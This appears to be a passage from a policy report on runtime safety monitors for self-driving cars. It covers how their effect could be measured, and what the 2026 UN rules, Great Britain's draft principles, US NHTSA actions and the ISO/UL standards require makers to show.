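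A single death is worse still, because it reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. The least favourable distribution then puts all the probability of an acceptable death rate at a rate of exactly zero, which the death rules out. To avoid this, the assessor also has to state and justify the lowest believable rate.

The old version's record can count as evidence for a new version in a similar way. If the maker has 95% confidence in the old version and is 90% sure that the update made nothing worse, it can claim at least 85% confidence in the new version before that version has driven at all. The school-bus case suggests that the 90% is hard to justify.

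### Isolating the monitor's effect

To find out what a monitor contributes, researchers need to know what the same car would have done without it.

The cheapest way to check whether a monitor's interventions prevent crashes is to replay them in a simulator with the monitor removed. If the monitor made the car brake for a pedestrian, engineers rebuild the scene, let the planner continue and see whether the car would have stopped in time. Volvo's simulations of the Uber crash did the reverse, adding a braking system that had been switched off. Replay puts nobody at risk and uses situations from real roads, but the outcome depends on how the simulated road users react, as it does when engineers continue a shadow-mode recording. The simulator also has to generate the sensor data for the car's new path. Outsiders can seldom repeat the work because the manufacturer owns the recordings and the simulator.

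A staged release does not rely on a simulator. The maker gives a new monitor to a random half of its cars and compares the two halves in the same cities over the same weeks. This is the only one of these designs that measures effects on real injuries. However, withholding a monitor that engineers believe saves lives would be hard to defend, because the pedestrians near the cars without it never agreed to take part. Comparing an old monitor with its replacement is easier to justify while there is doubt about which is better. Choosing at random which cars get an update first is also easier to justify if the maker has to release it gradually anyway.

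Small reductions in crashes would take years to detect. At a baseline of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate, each half of the fleet would have to drive about 530 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction at the usual 5% significance level. That would take about five years at Waymo's recent pace, and the software would have changed many times by then. If a monitor halved injury crashes, detecting the effect would take about 70 million miles for each half, or eight months. Near misses are more frequent, so a change in their rate would be detectable sooner, but like any leading indicator they would first need to be checked against injuries.

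Fault injection makes up for the shortage of errors by creating them. Engineers delete a pedestrian from the detector's output and check whether the monitor detects the error. In simulation, they could run 299 such tests in a day. But deleting a detection leaves the camera image clear and the radar working, so the error is easier to detect than one caused by fog that affects every sensor. The catch rate applies to the errors that engineers thought of, in the proportions they chose.

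Nobody should inject faults into a car that is driving itself among real pedestrians. Testing on a closed track with dummies is safe but slow. Testers could also inject faults in traffic into a copy of the software that does not control the car, while an unaltered copy or a human drives. That would test the monitor in real rain and streets, but not what happens after it makes the car brake.

Published intervention logs would let outsiders do some of this work. A useful log would record the software version, the miles driven, what triggered each intervention, how hard the car braked and what happened next. Waymo already publishes files that link each of its crashes to the federal report, so publishing intervention logs is plausible too. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month, place and type of operation. Calculating any intervention rate would also require this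 mileage data.

Makers have reasons not to publish their recordings and logs. The recordings show people who never agreed to be filmed, and detailed logs could reveal a monitor's thresholds to competitors. Publication could also distort the figures. If the press or a regulator treats every intervention as a near-crash, makers can most easily improve their records by raising the alarm threshold, which will cause the monitor to miss more dangers.

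## What regulators and standards require makers to show

Makers have reasons to keep their logs private, so what outsiders learn about a monitor depends largely on what the law requires makers to disclose. A rule could require a runtime check in the car, a safety case kept up to date, fleet monitoring after release, or measurements showing that any of these works.

| Rule or standard | Runtime check | Maintained safety case | Monitoring after release | Measured proof that these work |
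|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules of June 2026 | Indirectly, because the car must fall back safely | Safety case, plus safety management for the system's whole life | Yes | Evidence for the whole system, few fixed pass marks |
| Great Britain, 2024 Act and draft principles | Yes, the car should recognise its limits | Not in the principles | By the government | Comparison with careful drivers, no number |
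| US crash-reporting order | No | No | Yes, for crashes | No |
| US exemption for Zoox | None announced | None announced | Yes, including inappropriate stops | None announced for the driving software |
| Planned US performance standards | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Yes, by objective tests |
| ISO 21448 | One possible measure | Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes | Against targets the maker sets |
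| ISO/PAS 8800 | One possible measure | Yes, for the AI component | Yes | Against targets the maker sets |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Indirectly, through fallback | Yes, for the whole ADS | Yes | Against targets the maker sets |
| UL 4600 | If the safety case relies on one | Yes | Yes, with safety performance indicators (SPIs) | Against thresholds the maker sets |

None of the rules and standards in the table sets a figure for how much danger a runtime monitor has to remove.

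### The UN rules

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* reports that a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the same rules for automated driving systems (ADS) in two separate votes on 24 June 2026. One vote was under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, which allows a vehicle produced in one country to be sold in the others without further controls. The other was under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no such mutual recognition.

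The 1958 version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. With 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour.

Under the 1998 agreement, each country must still start its own process for putting the rules into national law. A country that decides it can't do so must notify the forum and explain why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The UN rules therefore do not yet bind a maker that sells only in the United States. China already has a mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website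 that tracks vehicle regulation and summarises the UN working papers. China's representative said the standard builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

The main duties in the UN rules are:

- The maker must run a safety management system that covers the ADS throughout its life and passes an audit, according to UN News (2026).
- It must submit a safety case showing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk.
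- After release, it must monitor performance and report critical and significant occurrences. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes this duty and the safety case.
- The car must record safety-relevant data.
- If the car needs a person to take over and nobody does, it must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", as AUTOCRYPT explains. This is the rules' term for the state that a minimal risk manoeuvre should reach.

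According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British working paper lists leaving the operational design domain (ODD) among the reasons for going to a mitigated risk condition, along with faults, collisions and remote termination. To respond to fog, the example car must first detect that visibility has fallen below its ODD limit. The rules therefore require some form of runtime check in practice, even if the maker can choose the technique. Failure to detect a pedestrian in clear weather is harder to match to a listed reason, because the car has neither left its ODD nor developed a fault.

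The working groups have also not settled what counts as a failed stop. Under their draft guidance, a stop fails when the ADS does not reach a safe state in the way its maker's safety case describes. They removed wording about where the car stops and postponed deciding what to do when the chosen place contributes to a collision. A Canadian proposal lists "stopped in lane" as a possible resting position. A car could therefore stop in a live motorway lane without this counting as a failure, if its safety case describes that kind of stop.

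A May 2026 proposal specifies recording images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). That would have covered the whole 5.6 seconds in which Uber's software tracked Elaine Herzberg. But investigators would also need the monitor's output to find out whether it raised an alarm, because the images show only the street.

### How much the UN rules leave to judgement

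According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Makers must still test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that their simulators are credible.

The required level of safety is that of a "competent and careful human driver". Under the draft guidance, makers explain how they determine and apply this concept, so two makers could choose very different benchmarks. For example, the Waymo and IIHS estimates of San Francisco's human injury-crash rate differ by a factor of about five.

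The British government also found that some requirements in the regulation have no specific assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. Where a requirement has no specific provision, an assessor knows what the maker has to achieve but not how to check whether it has.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late change to the rules concerns how makers describe the car's response to failures, including any redundancy and diversity of systems. Such a description is useful, but it doesn't show, for example, how often fog disables two different sensors at once.

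A second phase of work is due to start in The Hague in December 2026 and to produce draft amendments by January 2029. Its agenda includes remote assistance, system updates and end-to-end driving models. Japan has proposed identifying the problems end-to-end models raise before deciding whether they need their own requirements. Its concerns include the difficulty of reproducing a model's behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. For now, makers of end-to-end models have the same general duties as other makers.

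The European Commission has started testing possible safety performance indicators (SPIs). It checked how well two simple indicators separated crashes from normal driving in SHRP2, a collection of recordings of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that a random crash would be rated more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

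This is a sensible first step, but people drove these cars, and recognising a crash from the seconds around it is easier than using near misses to predict crashes a year later. To test such predictions, researchers would need to follow automated fleets over time and see whether those with worse indicators later crash more.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would regulate learned models through the maker's procedures for data, testing, changes and monitoring. It is meant to avoid specific tests for each AI product and new approvals for each model update. A maker that retrains its detector every month can't wait half a year for each approval. But somebody also has to test the updated car, as shown by Waymo's August 2025 update, after which its cars passed stopped school buses.

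### Great Britain's draft principles

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which it will use to decide whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform against the principles after they enter service. According to the National Law Review (2026), the government published a draft with ten principles on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September.

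One principle is that a self-driving vehicle should operate autonomously only within the limits of its design. It should recognise those limits, including the ADS's capability to perform the driving task, and have a strategy for when it may exceed them. This comes close to requiring a runtime monitor for learned components, because a dirty camera lens can reduce a detector's capability even when the weather and the road are within the ODD.

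The principle doesn't specify how reliably or how early the car should recognise its limits. SelfOracle, for example, gave fewer false alarms at its stricter threshold but missed about twice as many failures. An assessor couldn't use the principle to decide which setting, if either, was acceptable.

The draft is more precise about the human benchmark, which should be British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, driving in similar places and circumstances. This would meet Koopman's objection to using the average driver as a benchmark, but the missing mileage data would make it hard to apply. If a maker removed drunk drivers' crashes from the national figures but left in their miles, careful drivers would appear safer than they are. The maker's target would then be too strict, which is safer than one that is too lenient but could keep a good system off the road.

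### The United States

The United States does not yet have a federal performance standard for how an ADS drives. NHTSA relies instead on defect investigations, recalls and an order that requires companies to report crashes. Under the latest version of the order, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADS and 787 involving driver assistance between June and the end of 2025, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

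NHTSA says its contact with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. This is good evidence that reporting leads to action. But without mileage data, the counts can't be used to compare companies.

In July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi. The exemption lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox still needs permission from individual states, the law firm Hunton (2026) notes.

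The exemption covers parts of eight equipment standards, such as those for windscreen wipers, mirrors, lamps and brakes. NHTSA (2026) granted it because it judged the vehicle to be at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told an interviewer that the vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but the agency still wanted to make sure "the automated driving system will operate appropriately". According to Carrier Management (2026), Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems.

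NHTSA's "operational authorization" sets the conditions under which the cars may drive. NHTSA used to fix one set of terms for a vehicle's whole life, but found this impractical for an ADS whose software and ODD keep changing. It can now issue a narrow authorization first and change it later if the technology improves or a safety problem appears.

NHTSA's authorization scheme resembles dynamic safety assurance, with the regulator adjusting the limits. In its description of the scheme, NHTSA does not specify what measurements would justify a wider authorization, so the decision rests on the agency's judgement. The scheme applies to Zoox because of its unconventional equipment. A company that installs the same driving software in a car that meets every equipment standard needs no exemption, and so gets no operational authorization.

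NHTSA began work on performance standards for ADS in March 2026. American law requires such standards to be practicable and objective, with test procedures that let a maker check its own compliance. A safety case is hard to reconcile with these requirements because two competent assessors can disagree about whether its argument is convincing. In its comments on the UN draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, asked for clear, objective requirements and questioned whether the safety case was compatible with the American system.

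NHTSA is funding A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium, to gather data for the standards. The agency is also updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017. The guidance will be voluntary and may include chapters on safety cases, emergency scenes and continuous monitoring after deployment. Comments are open until July 2027.

### The ISO and UL standards

Technical standards go into more detail about engineering, although companies only have to follow them if a law or contract requires it.

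ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, such as a working detector that misses people in fog. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets criteria they set beforehand. After release, they have to watch for hazards they did not foresee and reassess the risk. The standard applies to both learned models and hand-written software.

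ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. Under it, a maker derives requirements for the learned component from the vehicle's requirements, shows that the training and test data are suitable, and builds an argument that the component is safe. This approach is similar to AMLAS. The document also covers measures during operation, including monitoring the component and assessing changes to it. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard.

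ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of the whole ADS, and its safety after release. A maker could use ISO/PAS 8800 to build the safety argument for its pedestrian detector and ISO/TS 5083 to build the larger argument that includes it. The larger argument also has to cover the fallback.

UL 4600 centres on the safety case and lists topics that the case must address. For a learned model, these include the training data and the effects of later changes. After release, the maker uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to check the claims in the safety case. An assessor checks the argument and its evidence, but the standard sets no pass mark for driving performance.

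A maker that set itself weak targets could follow all four documents with a weak monitor, as long as nobody challenged those targets. The assessor's independence and knowledge therefore matter a great deal.

### Auditing a process and measuring its effect

An audit of whether engineers followed a safety procedure can find no faults even when the runtime monitor fails to catch many of the detector's dangerous misses. Suppose the maker of the example car has a written procedure for investigating missed pedestrians, a named person in charge, and records showing that engineers followed the procedure in the last ten cases. An auditor checks these and finds no faults. A second team then labels a random sample of drives and finds that the monitor caught only half of the dangerous misses.

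An audit can find problems before anyone is hurt. If nobody at the company is responsible for reviewing road data, an auditor can discover this on the first day, but the problem might take years to show up in crash rates. Procedures remain useful when the software changes, whereas a measurement applies to the version tested. A maker also can't pass an audit by tuning its model to a known set of test scenes.

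Following a good procedure doesn't guarantee a good result. An auditor would probably have approved of how Waymo traced and tried to correct its school-bus defect, yet the violations continued after the update. Measurements also make it easier to treat companies equally, since a test with a stated result makes it harder for a company to hide a poor system behind a persuasive safety case.

Many people think fixed numerical thresholds would be premature, and the evidence for choosing them is thin. The European Commission is still testing basic indicators on human drivers, and NHTSA expects to spend three years gathering data. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

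A badly chosen threshold could also favor the wrong system. In simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57% as the driving network improved. Under a rule requiring 70% coverage, the early version would have passed and the later one would have failed, although the two crashed about equally often with the monitor.

Waiting for ideal data is also risky, because a regulator may set its first threshold after most robotaxis are already on the road. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, and the International Energy Agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million robotaxis by 2035.

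Regulators could require measurements now and set pass marks later. For every software version, each maker would report how much its monitors improve safety, how much hazard remains and how much they reduce the system's availability, using common definitions. NHTSA has already asked Tesla for similar figures in its investigation of FSD. To make such figures comparable, the regulator would have to choose the test scenarios and keep some secret, or makers would tune their monitors to the test.
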